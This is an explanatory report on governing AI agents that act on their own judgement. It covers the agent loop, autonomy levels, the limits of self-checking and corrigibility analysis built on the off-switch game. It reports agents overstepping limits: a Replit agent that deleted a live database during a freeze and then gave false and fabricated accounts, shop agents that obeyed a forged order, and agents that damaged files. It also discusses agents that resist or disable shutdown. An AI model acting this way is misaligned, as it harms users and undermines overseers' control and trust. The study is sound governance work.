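# Governing AI agents that decide by their own internal models

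## What is an agent that decides by its own internal model?

An AI agent is a system in which a model receives a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as databases, email, web browsers and program code. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The network can only produce text on its own, so developers turn it into an agent by adding software that runs some of its output as commands and feeds the results back in. Companies began using these agents in large numbers in late 2023, mostly for programming and customer support, and public bodies in the United States and Britain have since started using them too.

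Governing an agent means deciding what it may do and who is responsible for what it did, and having a way to notice problems and intervene. An engineer can read ordinary software and see what it will do next, but an agent's next step is computed from billions of learned numbers rather than from rules someone wrote. If no person or independent check can stop that step before it takes effect, the learned model alone determines what the agent does.

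Researchers disagree on what counts as an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a usage study by the company that makes the Claude models, includes any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, uses a stricter definition that requires a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. The stricter definition is more useful here because the system makes its decisions in that loop.

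### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes apart the loop inside Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. It goes roughly like this:

1. The surrounding software assembles the context, which is all the text the model will work from: standing instructions, a list of tools with a description of each, some facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request.
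2. The model processes that text and produces more. The new text is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request to an outside system, such as "run this command in this folder".
3. If it is a tool call, the software executes it and appends the result to the context.
4. The software sends the longer context back to the model, which chooses again with the new information in front of it.
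5. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

A model can make hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the next. Each call adds to the context, and every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once, so Codex eventually replaces the history with a shorter version. Late in a long task, the model therefore chooses its next action using a condensed account of what happened earlier.

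*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) says that the mainstream coding agents share much the same cycle, which stops when the model "elects to deliver rather than act". The model therefore also decides when to stop, unless someone has added a limit such as a maximum number of rounds.

### What belongs to the model and what to the harness

The software around the model is called the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment. It excludes the model's weights (the learned numbers) and whatever the agent is working on, such as a customer database. The model only turns a context into a next output, and the harness does everything else: it builds the context, offers the tools, executes the calls, keeps the memory, retries what failed and writes the log.

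Gertler and colleagues split the harness into eight components, two of which are easy to confuse. The sandbox is a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs that the agent can reach. The permission model determines which actions inside that boundary run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Either can fail without the other, since an agent in a sound sandbox can still delete everything in its own workspace, while an approval policy can't contain a process that has escaped the sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own command-line tool, and that tools a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits.

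Standing instructions are also part of the harness, but they are much weaker than controls enforced in code. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of instructing Claude never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. This instruction only adds text to the context, so whether the agent complies depends on the model. A harness that blocks the "submit" call until somebody clicks a button works whatever the model outputs.

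The harness also affects what an agent can do. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a test of programming tasks, the same Claude model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, according to figures collected by Gertler and colleagues. A model's ability can therefore be stated only for a particular harness. The boundary between model and harness is also blurring, since developers train models together with particular harnesses, and some coding agents now write parts of their own harnesses.

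### One report, prepared three ways

Suppose a sales manager wants a report every quarter, drawn from the company's customer database and emailed to the regional heads.

The company could build a fixed workflow, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines as a system that runs models and tools "through predefined code paths". Each quarter, a scheduled program runs the same database query, puts the figures into a template, has a language model write a paragraph of commentary, and emails the result to a stored list of addresses. The model might write bad commentary, but it cannot query another table or add a recipient, because the program has no code that would let it.

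Or the company could have the model recommend actions and a person carry them out. The model might suggest a query for an analyst to run, or draft text that the analyst corrects, addresses and sends. This is a supervised system, meaning that a person or some independent check must approve its proposed actions before they take effect. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, argues that this arrangement doesn't change who is responsible, since a human makes the final decision. The study adds "in theory at least", because people can slip into approving proposals without checking them.

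The third option is an agent that does the whole job. It has a database login and an email account, and it can run code. The manager types one sentence. The agent lists the tables, finds two whose customer counts disagree, and picks one. It computes the totals, notices a drop in the northern region, and pulls individual accounts to explain it. Then it puts those accounts in a spreadsheet, looks up the regional heads in the staff directory, and emails them the spreadsheet.

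No person chose the table or decided that named customers belonged in an attachment, though each of those choices might be sensible. Reed and colleagues call this full autonomy, where the AI makes decisions and carries them out without human approval. The flexibility is useful for some tasks, and Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It recommends something simpler wherever that will work, so a report whose format never changes probably doesn't need an agent.

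### What "internal decision model" means

Why did the agent pick one table over the other? The only complete answer is that its weights, applied to that context, made that output likely. The internal decision model is exactly this: what the agent has learned, held in the model's weights and applied to its current context, which determines its next action. In symbols, with $c_t$ for the context at step $t$ and $\theta$ for the weights, the system draws its next action $a_t$ from a probability distribution:

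$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The tool then returns a result $o_t$, and the harness appends the action and result to the context to form $c_{t+1}$. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works, so only the context changes.

Developers produce the model's weights by first training it on text and then, as Reid and colleagues describe, rewarding it on tasks whose results a program can check, which improves its ability to plan several steps and use tools. Nobody writes a rule such as "when two tables disagree, prefer the billing table". The system draws its outputs from a distribution that small changes in wording can shift, so the same request may lead to one execution path (the sequence of steps, with their inputs and outputs) in April and another in July.

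Some other AI systems decide by way of an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts what each possible action would lead to. A classic chess engine is the simplest case. It works out the positions that follow from each legal move, scores them, and plays the move with the best score. The general form, for a situation $s$, is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each outcome $s'$ and $V$ says how good that outcome is. An engineer can open up such a system, look at which outcome it predicted and what value it assigned, and change $V$ if the values are wrong.

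A language-model agent does not need such a component. Its weights may well contain something that works like a prediction of consequences, but there is no separate $P$ or $V$ to inspect or edit. Many agents write out a plan, and Codex has a tool for updating one. But the plan is only text in the context, so the model can depart from it at the next step. The plan also may not show the real basis of the model's choices.

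This report uses words like "decides" and "plans" as Reid and colleagues do, to describe patterns of output that people would associate with planning if a person produced them, without implying that the machinery resembles human thought.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

In the example, the manager chose the goal and the agent chose everything else. Reed and colleagues call the freedom to choose the goal "goal autonomy", which they say only the human user has. They call the freedom to choose how to reach it "solution autonomy", which the user grants to the AI. The distinction appeals to lawyers because there is always a human who chose the goal.

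In practice, the manager's instructions leave gaps, such as whether a customer who left in August counts, or whether the northern head may see the southern accounts. The agent has to fill these gaps, and how it fills them changes what the manager gets. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer, and says it trains Claude to pause at the second kind. But the agent has to recognise which kind it is facing, and this also depends on its internal decision model.

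Goals don't always come from a person, either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts as a "user" anyone or anything that issues the initial request, including another agent. If the reporting agent hands the northern figures to a second agent, it sets that agent's goal. The claim that only humans have goal autonomy holds for the manager's original request, but it gets harder to defend with each later handover.

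### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades, from remote-controlled undersea vehicles to self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the role left for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while one with dozens of tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has the reverse. A developer can choose how autonomous an agent is, and can require even a very capable one to ask before every step.

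Applied to the quarterly report, their five levels look like this:

| Level | The user is | How the report gets made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | The manager plans and runs the work. The agent suggests a query or summarises a table on request. |
| 2 | a collaborator | Manager and agent share a plan and divide the steps. The manager can edit the agent's work or take it over. |
| 3 | a consultant | The agent leads and asks which figures matter. The manager can comment or pause it, but not take over. |
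| 4 | an approver | The agent works alone. It stops when it is stuck, for instance without a password, or before consequential actions such as sending the email. |
| 5 | an observer | The agent does everything, email included. The manager can read its activity log and switch it off. |

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified when the agent runs in a closed environment or when human involvement demonstrably makes the result worse.

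The scale has caught on to some extent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts it. Its labels can be confused with those of a rival scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside it. The rival scale names the AI's role instead of the user's, so its "consultant" is a fairly passive AI that waits for a human to call on it.

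The levels don't specify who decides when the user gets a say. At level 4, the manager might list in advance the actions that need approval, and the harness might block the email tool until she gives it, whatever the model does. Or the instructions might tell the agent to ask before doing anything consequential. The model then judges what is consequential, which Feng and colleagues concede is hard to do reliably. An agent classed as level 4 can therefore send an important email without asking, as a level 5 agent would. So agents that decide by their own internal model include all level 5 agents and any lower-level agent whose duty to ask exists only as an instruction.

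### Oversight before, during and after action

People can control an agent at three stages. Oversight before action, or anticipatory oversight, means setting limits on what the agent may do. The manager might give it read-only access to two tables and let it email only company addresses. She might also approve a plan before the agent carries it out, as users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can.

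In oversight during action, a person or program monitors the agent as it works and flags anything suspicious, and someone can interrupt the agent or shut it off. This kind of oversight also includes approval gates, where the agent must wait for a person to allow an action. Although a gate comes before the action it guards, it counts as oversight during action because someone has to be available mid-task to answer. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often.

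Oversight after action relies on records. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* recommends logging, as standard practice, every function the agent called and every change that followed. For the quarterly report, such a log would show which spreadsheet went to whom, but it would not undo the sending of the email. Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective oversight is no longer an effective way to manage risk once AI acts autonomously, though records still help to repair damage and establish who was responsible.

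The amount of work agents do without human intervention is easiest to see inside the companies that build them. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These times don't show how long the agents ran. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the rise may come from people getting better at picking tasks for agents.

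## Why is such an agent harder to govern than a supervised system?

An analyst who runs the queries a model suggests and sends the email herself can catch mistakes before they reach anyone. When an agent does the whole job, that safeguard is gone, and a mistake takes effect as soon as the harness runs the tool call. Removing the analyst also weakens the usual grounds for holding somebody responsible and makes most ways of managing an employee useless. The agent judges its own work, and whether it asks for help may depend on how confident it is that it can manage alone.

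### Foreseeing and controlling what the agent does

Regulation mostly works by holding people responsible for what they control. A bank's compliance staff, for example, have to know what could go wrong, take measures against it, and explain any failure afterwards. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI undermines all three. They rely on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's principle that holding an organisation accountable makes sense only if it knows about a risk and can control it at the same time.

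A sales manager who has an AI agent prepare her quarterly report knows only part of what she needs to govern it. She knows what the report is for and who will read it, but not how the model usually behaves when two tables disagree. The model's developer may know that from testing, but doesn't know that anyone has connected the model to a customer database. A third company may have adapted the model for sales teams and know a little of both. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the missing knowledge doesn't reach the manager. Suppliers keep it confidential, or don't realise they have created a risk. Some risks also come from how the suppliers' separate choices interact, so they appear only once the system is in use.

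The manager's choice to use the agent doesn't settle whether she should answer for what it does. The law doesn't make people answer for everything their contractors and machines do. Their responsibility depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions they took, so treating the agent like a contractor or a machine raises the original problem again.

The argument also implies that firms have a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because doing so produces evidence that they knew about a problem when they could otherwise plausibly plead ignorance. Reed and colleagues expect firms to prefer not knowing when they would learn of a problem too late to prevent harm but early enough to be held responsible.

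The argument is weaker than it first appears, because people can foresee a kind of act without foreseeing the particular act. Although nobody could have predicted that the agent would attach the northern region's accounts to this quarter's email, anyone could have predicted that an agent with a database login and an email account might send customer data to the wrong person, and could have limited its access. Reed and colleagues accept that users may still foresee general categories of risk.

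The Dutch data protection authority applied similar reasoning to the tax authority's automated scoring system, which had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the regulator rejected this defence because the tax authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output. So somebody can still be responsible, but mainly for the earlier decision about what the system may do and access. Existing law fits this only partly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act assumes systems have clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined human roles.

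### Why an agent can't be managed like an employee

Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, who knows more about the work and may want different things. Shareholders have this problem with chief executives, and clients have it with lawyers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies the theory to AI agents and finds that the problem applies to them much more than the usual solutions do.

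The gap in knowledge exists before the work starts. An employer can't be sure how competent an applicant is, and a user can't be sure that a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised task. The gap remains after the work is finished. The manager sees a tidy spreadsheet, but to find out whether the agent chose the right table, she would have to redo much of the analysis she wanted to avoid by delegating.

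The law narrows the information gap with human agents by requiring them to disclose important facts that they know or should know. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to apply to AI agents. What an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately are open scientific questions.

Employers also give people reasons to act well, such as bonuses for good work and the risk of a fine, a damaged reputation or dismissal for cheating. An AI agent doesn't by default value money, reputation or freedom, so these incentives don't influence it. A developer could try to train an agent to care about its own money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its own freedom might likewise have a reason to resist being switched off. The manager can still stop using the agent, but that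 ends the problem without having deterred it, and it may be expensive if the business depends on the agent.

Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail because they are not competent at the task, especially when it differs from anything in their training. This point seems more important for everyday work. With people, the main worry is motivation, as when a chief executive serves himself at the shareholders' expense. But an AI customer service agent that misstates the company's refund policy gains nothing by doing so, and a bonus would not make it more accurate. In early 2025, Kolt described the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests as limited but growing.

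Monitoring doesn't depend on an agent's motives, so it carries over to AI agents better than pay or penalties do. But it becomes harder when an agent works faster than anyone can read, and people often use agents for work whose quality is hard to judge. Kolt quotes three legal scholars on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking humans to monitor systems that are meant to outperform humans. Kolt calls using other AI agents as monitors promising but potentially perilous, since they can fail in the same ways.

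Agents are easier to govern than the comparison with employees suggests, for two reasons. First, the companies that build and deploy them care about fines and reputation, and can retrain a model or restrict its access. But the manager then has a principal-agent problem with the company as well, since a profit-making developer's interests may differ from hers. Second, developers can test an agent more thoroughly than any employer can test an applicant. They can run the same quarter's report a thousand times on dummy data and count the mistakes. They learn a good deal about the agent's competence this way, provided the real database resembles the dummy one.

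### When the agent checks its own work

Suppose an agent makes one harmful mistake in every 100 actions. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of the mistakes lets 20% through:

$$0.01 \times 0.20 = 0.002, \text{ or 1 action in 500}$$

Now suppose the agent reviews its own actions instead. Whatever misunderstanding caused a mistake may also make the mistake look right on review. If the self-check catches only 20%, then 80% get through:

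$$0.01 \times 0.80 = 0.008, \text{ or 1 action in 125}$$

Four times as many mistakes take effect, even though both arrangements include a review step.

These rates are invented, but a 20% catch rate is not unrealistically low. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open models answer questions about medical images, then asked each model, in a fresh context, whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers and caught the other 29%.

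To test whether the models were simply lenient with all errors, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six without saying which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the original answer and making the model solve the problem again did little to help, because in 79% of cases it made the same error or a compatible one.

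Larger models working as agents show a similar weakness. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks. The models were among the best at the time but have since been superseded. One agent changed the code, then a second agent built on the same model reviewed the change and estimated the chance that it worked. The second agent could explore the code but could not see the test results.

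| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

One of the tasks required a program to return a new identifier in its search results. The agent added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The change looked small and plausible to the reviewer, which gave it an 85% chance of working. Another reviewer, instructed to look for bugs, followed the data further and found that a later function would leave the new field out. It gave the change a 25% chance, and the change failed.

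Across the three models, reviewers rated 72% of failed changes at least 70% likely to work, compared with 45% when they were told to look for bugs. GPT's estimates, however, fell about as much for good changes as for bad ones, so it became less confident without getting better at telling them apart.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, measuring how much more often answers were right when a checker had accepted them than when there was no check. Checkers from a different model family gave the largest improvement and self-checks the smallest, and the benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Part of the explanation may be harmless, since some newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less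 for a second check to catch.

Using another company's model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee independence, though. Kaddour and colleagues tested reviewers from a different model family on 25 tasks and found them overconfident too. GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own. When all three models, each from a different company, predicted success or failure before any work began, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

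A reviewer must also be capable enough to find the error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models as checkers of answers to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro spotted errors least often in its own answers, which fits the other findings. But Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three checkers compared, could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers, even though it had not produced them.

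The imagined reviewer who catches 80% therefore needs both ability and different blind spots from the agent's. For a narrow question, a short program can be the reviewer. One that rejects any email address outside the company can't check whether the report is right, but it won't repeat the agent's mistake if the agent misreads the staff directory.

### How small errors add up

A 1% error rate sounds tolerable until the agent takes 100 actions. If each action goes right with probability 0.99, and mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that all 100 go right is

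$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

So nearly two jobs in three contain at least one mistake. The same calculation shows how much the quality of the check matters on longer jobs:

| Check on each action | Mistakes that get through | Chance of a clean run of 10 actions | 100 actions | 500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| Self-check catching 20% | 1 in 125 | 92% | 45% | 2% |
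| Independent reviewer catching 80% | 1 in 500 | 98% | 82% | 37% |

Over ten actions the choice of reviewer hardly shows. Over 100 it decides whether most jobs come out clean.

The calculation assumes that every mistake is permanent, which is often untrue in real work. A programming agent that misspells a function name, for example, gets an error message and tries again. If the agent notices and fixes 90% of its mistakes before they do harm, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 1 in 100 actions to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of completing 100 actions without one rises to about 90%. This is one reason agents can finish long tasks despite making many small errors.

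An agent can recover from a mistake only if there is some sign of it and the damage is reversible. The agent can rerun a failed query, but a query on the wrong table returns plausible numbers, and no later step can unsend an email. Asking the model to check its own answer is a poor substitute for an outside signal. When Jin and colleagues fed models' verdicts back to them for five rounds of self-correction, the models fixed between 1.5% and 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the set of questions. Those were small models working on images, with no error messages to learn from, so a coding agent that can run tests should do considerably better.

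A drop in an agent's confidence partway through a task may not be a reliable signal to stop. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Confidence fell over the course of 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but the falls did not help predict failure. GPT's were about the same size whether the run succeeded or failed, and Claude's were slightly larger in the runs that succeeded. A rule such as "call a person when confidence drops" would have required a person in nearly all of Claude's runs and most of GPT's.

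Mistakes also aren't independent, which can make the result better or worse. If they cluster, a 1% average might mean that one job in 100 is wrong throughout and the other 99 are clean, far better than the 37 clean jobs expected if mistakes were independent. But an early mistake stays in the context and can cause errors in every later step. Some violations also arise only from a sequence of individually harmless steps, so a count of bad steps would miss them.

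The figure of 0.37 therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks and does not predict how any particular agent will perform. Supervision adds a chance to catch a mistake before the next step builds on it.

### When an agent has a reason to ask

A well-designed agent might make up for some of this by asking a person whenever it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it would have a reason to. In their model, a robot is considering an action on a person's behalf and doesn't know for certain whether the person would want it. The robot has three options:

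- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person.

Suppose the action is emailing the spreadsheet. With probability 0.6 the regional heads should have it, and sending it is worth +10. With probability 0.4 it contains accounts they shouldn't see, and sending it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth, on average,

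$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

If the overseer never makes a mistake, she allows the good email and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The agent does better by asking, even though it thinks the email is probably fine. Real overseers make mistakes, however. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the email is good or bad, asking is worth

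$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 + 0.4e \times (-10) = 6 - 10e$$

This beats acting at once only while $e$ is below 0.4.

The same calculation works for any level of confidence. If the agent believes the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, acting is worth $10(2p-1)$ and asking is worth $10(p-e)$. Asking is better when $e < 1-p$, that is, when the overseer is less likely to be wrong than the agent.

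| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking an overseer who errs 10% of the time | Asking pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 40% of the time |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 9 | never |

In the bottom row, the agent does worse if it asks a fallible overseer and no better if it asks a perfect one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that is certain what the person wants has no reason to defer unless the person is perfectly rational.

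Sometimes that is the right outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent may act when it should ask. Suppose the email has a 60% chance of being fine, but the agent puts it at 95%. With an overseer who errs 10% of the time, the agent values sending at 9 and asking at 8.5, so it sends the email. The true values were 2 for sending and 5 for asking. An underconfident agent gives up useful actions that it should have taken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend that designers represent an agent's uncertainty accurately, rather than making it as large as possible.

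The programming agents expected to succeed more than twice as often as they did, which suggests that overconfidence is a real problem, although confidence that code works isn't the same as confidence about what a user wants. Training can reduce overconfidence, at least on simple tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small agent state its confidence at every step of tasks in simulated environments, and rewarded it when that confidence matched how the whole task turned out. In live training on one environment, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss of performance. The agent learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was less good at telling whether its current attempt at a given task was going wrong.

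### What the off-switch game leaves out

The case for deferring depends on several assumptions, and later work has tested most of them.

The agent must aim for what the person wants. If training has given it some other aim, a person's veto is an obstacle to that aim, and being unsure about the person's wishes gives the agent no reason to wait. This is central to the wider problem of building systems that let people shut them down.

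The agent's model of the person must also be roughly right. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Ryan Carey showed that an agent with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can keep resisting correction even within the framework meant to prevent such resistance. The same work cites a contrasting result that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys every instruction.

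The agent must lose nothing by asking. If interrupting the manager loses the agent 1 point in the spreadsheet example, asking is worth $5 - 10e$, and the overseer's error rate $e$ must stay below 30% instead of 40%. For an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour, the losses from asking about each one could easily outweigh the benefit.

The game also has only one round, and the overseer's answer is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with other sources might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

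The person must know everything relevant that the agent knows. This fails in most real uses, because the manager hasn't seen the tables. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show what can happen then, using an agent that helps someone delete files. The person's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of deletion code that works on only one of the two systems, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

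| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one. The average result is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$. The agent can do better by asking only about the new-system code and running the old-system code without asking, which loses at most 1. That averages $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So even an agent whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by not asking. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information leads the agent to defer less.

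Some proposed designs don't rely on the agent's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) writes deference into the agent's reward functions and proves that this suffices in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) sets aside what the person wants and examines when it is best to use limited human attention.

A language-model agent also differs from all of these models, since it doesn't work out $6 - 10e$ before sending an email. The game shows what a rational helper would have reason to do, which helps in deciding what to train for, but it doesn't predict what a particular language model will do. It applies only where the agent can bypass the person, so an agent's overconfidence matters much less when the harness blocks the email tool until the manager approves.

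### Employees, inattentive reviewers and groups of agents

Opacity alone doesn't make agents ungovernable. Managers can't directly observe how their employees think either, and people often give tidy reasons for choices they made on instinct. Reed and colleagues note that firms already accept the risk that an employee might go rogue. They suggest that a workable standard for now is for an AI system to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation.

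They still think agents are less predictable than staff, because an agent can confuse correlation with cause, or tolerate risks that the firm using it would not, and neither is easy to spot in advance. Ten copies of one model also largely share the same blind spots, so they are less likely than ten employees to catch one another's mistakes. Reed and colleagues warn that even agents at competing firms could settle on the same strategy without colluding, because their training data overlaps. In a financial market, one bad judgement could then send many agents rushing into the same trade.

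Supervised systems fail too. If the analyst approves whatever the model suggests, she catches nothing, and one mistake per 100 decisions still gets through. If she skims and catches 20% of mistakes, she does no better than the agent's self-check. The advantage of supervision therefore depends on a competent and attentive reviewer, which a company can't get just by adding an approval step. But a company with a supervised system can improve the review by giving the analyst more time, better information or fewer decisions, while an agent that acts alone has no human review to improve until somebody adds it.

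Finally, a group of agents is harder to trace than a single agent. With one agent and one complete log, the manager can at least find out which table it used and when it sent the email. Kolt, citing Alan Chan and colleagues, notes that each sub-agent an agent creates can also malfunction or be attacked, and that stopping the first agent may require stopping all the others.

Independent checks make failures harder to trace, because a separate checking agent is one more component that can fail. Kaddour and colleagues leave open whether overconfidence compounds when several agents work together or their different views correct one another. A simple check, such as a fixed rule on the email server, adds almost nothing to trace, while a second language model that debates each step with the first adds a great deal.

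## What has happened when agents acted on their own judgement?

The best-documented cases range from an office shop that sold metal cubes at a loss to a break-in at another company's servers. In some, an agent did damage by accident and carried on with no sign of having recognised it. In others, the agent misjudged its authority, by obeying someone who had no right to give it orders or by doing something its user had never allowed. None of these cases establishes that a model acted on values of its own, which is harder to show. These failures call for different remedies. A backup, for instance, helps after an accident but does not stop an agent from obeying the wrong person.

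### A shop run by one agent, then by two

In 2025 Anthropic's Project Vend put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claudius set its own prices and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. It kept notes on its balances because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Its email tool, however, could not send real emails. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, played the wholesaler without making this clear to Claudius.

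The shop lost money. According to the technology news site The Decoder, employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Claudius was allowed to set prices, so it broke no rule, but it gave far too much weight to whoever was talking to it. A minimum price enforced by the checkout software would have blocked those sales.

Anthropic then gave Claudius more tools, including payment links that let it collect money before placing an order. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as the shop's "CEO" to put more pressure on Claudius to perform. The shop became profitable, and its loss-making weeks largely stopped.

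This is a weak test of supervised against unsupervised operation, because Anthropic also replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and made the software around the agent more complex. Only a run of the new shop without its CEO, Seymour Cash, could show how much the CEO contributed. Seymour Cash was also not much of an independent check, because it was another language-model agent meant to raise performance, and people could fool it in the same ways as Claudius.

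When Anthropic extended the test to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters there produced an official-looking document saying that the company's board had suspended the CEO's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, and after the two discussed it, Seymour Cash accepted the order. The shop then gave everything away and lost money again. Both agents had misjudged who had authority over them, and no outside check required proof that the order was genuine.

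### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin had frozen all changes and told the agent to show him any proposed change before making it. Nobody tricked the agent, but it deleted the database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. It also fabricated reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible, according to the local news site SFist (2025).

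The agent's claim that the data could not be recovered was false. Replit's documentation described a way to roll the database back, as The Stack pointed out, and the software blogger Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried it and got his data back. The lasting harm was small, but only because Lemkin ignored what the agent told him.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a post in which Replit's chief executive acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. His wording suggests a missing access control, because an agent doing development work should not have been able to delete live data, whatever it had been told about a code freeze.

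Why the agent did it is much less clear. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts, and some from the agent's replies to his questions. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated the word. But a model explaining a past action produces text that fits the conversation, and a person in that position might well say they panicked. The evidence shows that the agent exceeded its authority, but not whether it disregarded the freeze or lost track of it.

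### 290 reports of damaged files

A few days after the Replit story, Vanlightly came across a similar one in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents misusing the file system and breaks down the impact of 207 incidents and exploits. Most of these look like accidents.

Bad edits were more common than deletions. In 44% of cases, the agent wrote to files it should have left alone or wrote the wrong content. It replaced working source code with placeholders, emptied files, or replaced real data with generated data. Some agents also leaked passwords and access keys.

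In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets such as passwords (13%). Confining the agent to one folder would prevent much of this, but agents often have good reasons to leave it. Programs read settings stored elsewhere, installers write to shared directories, and users work across several folders.

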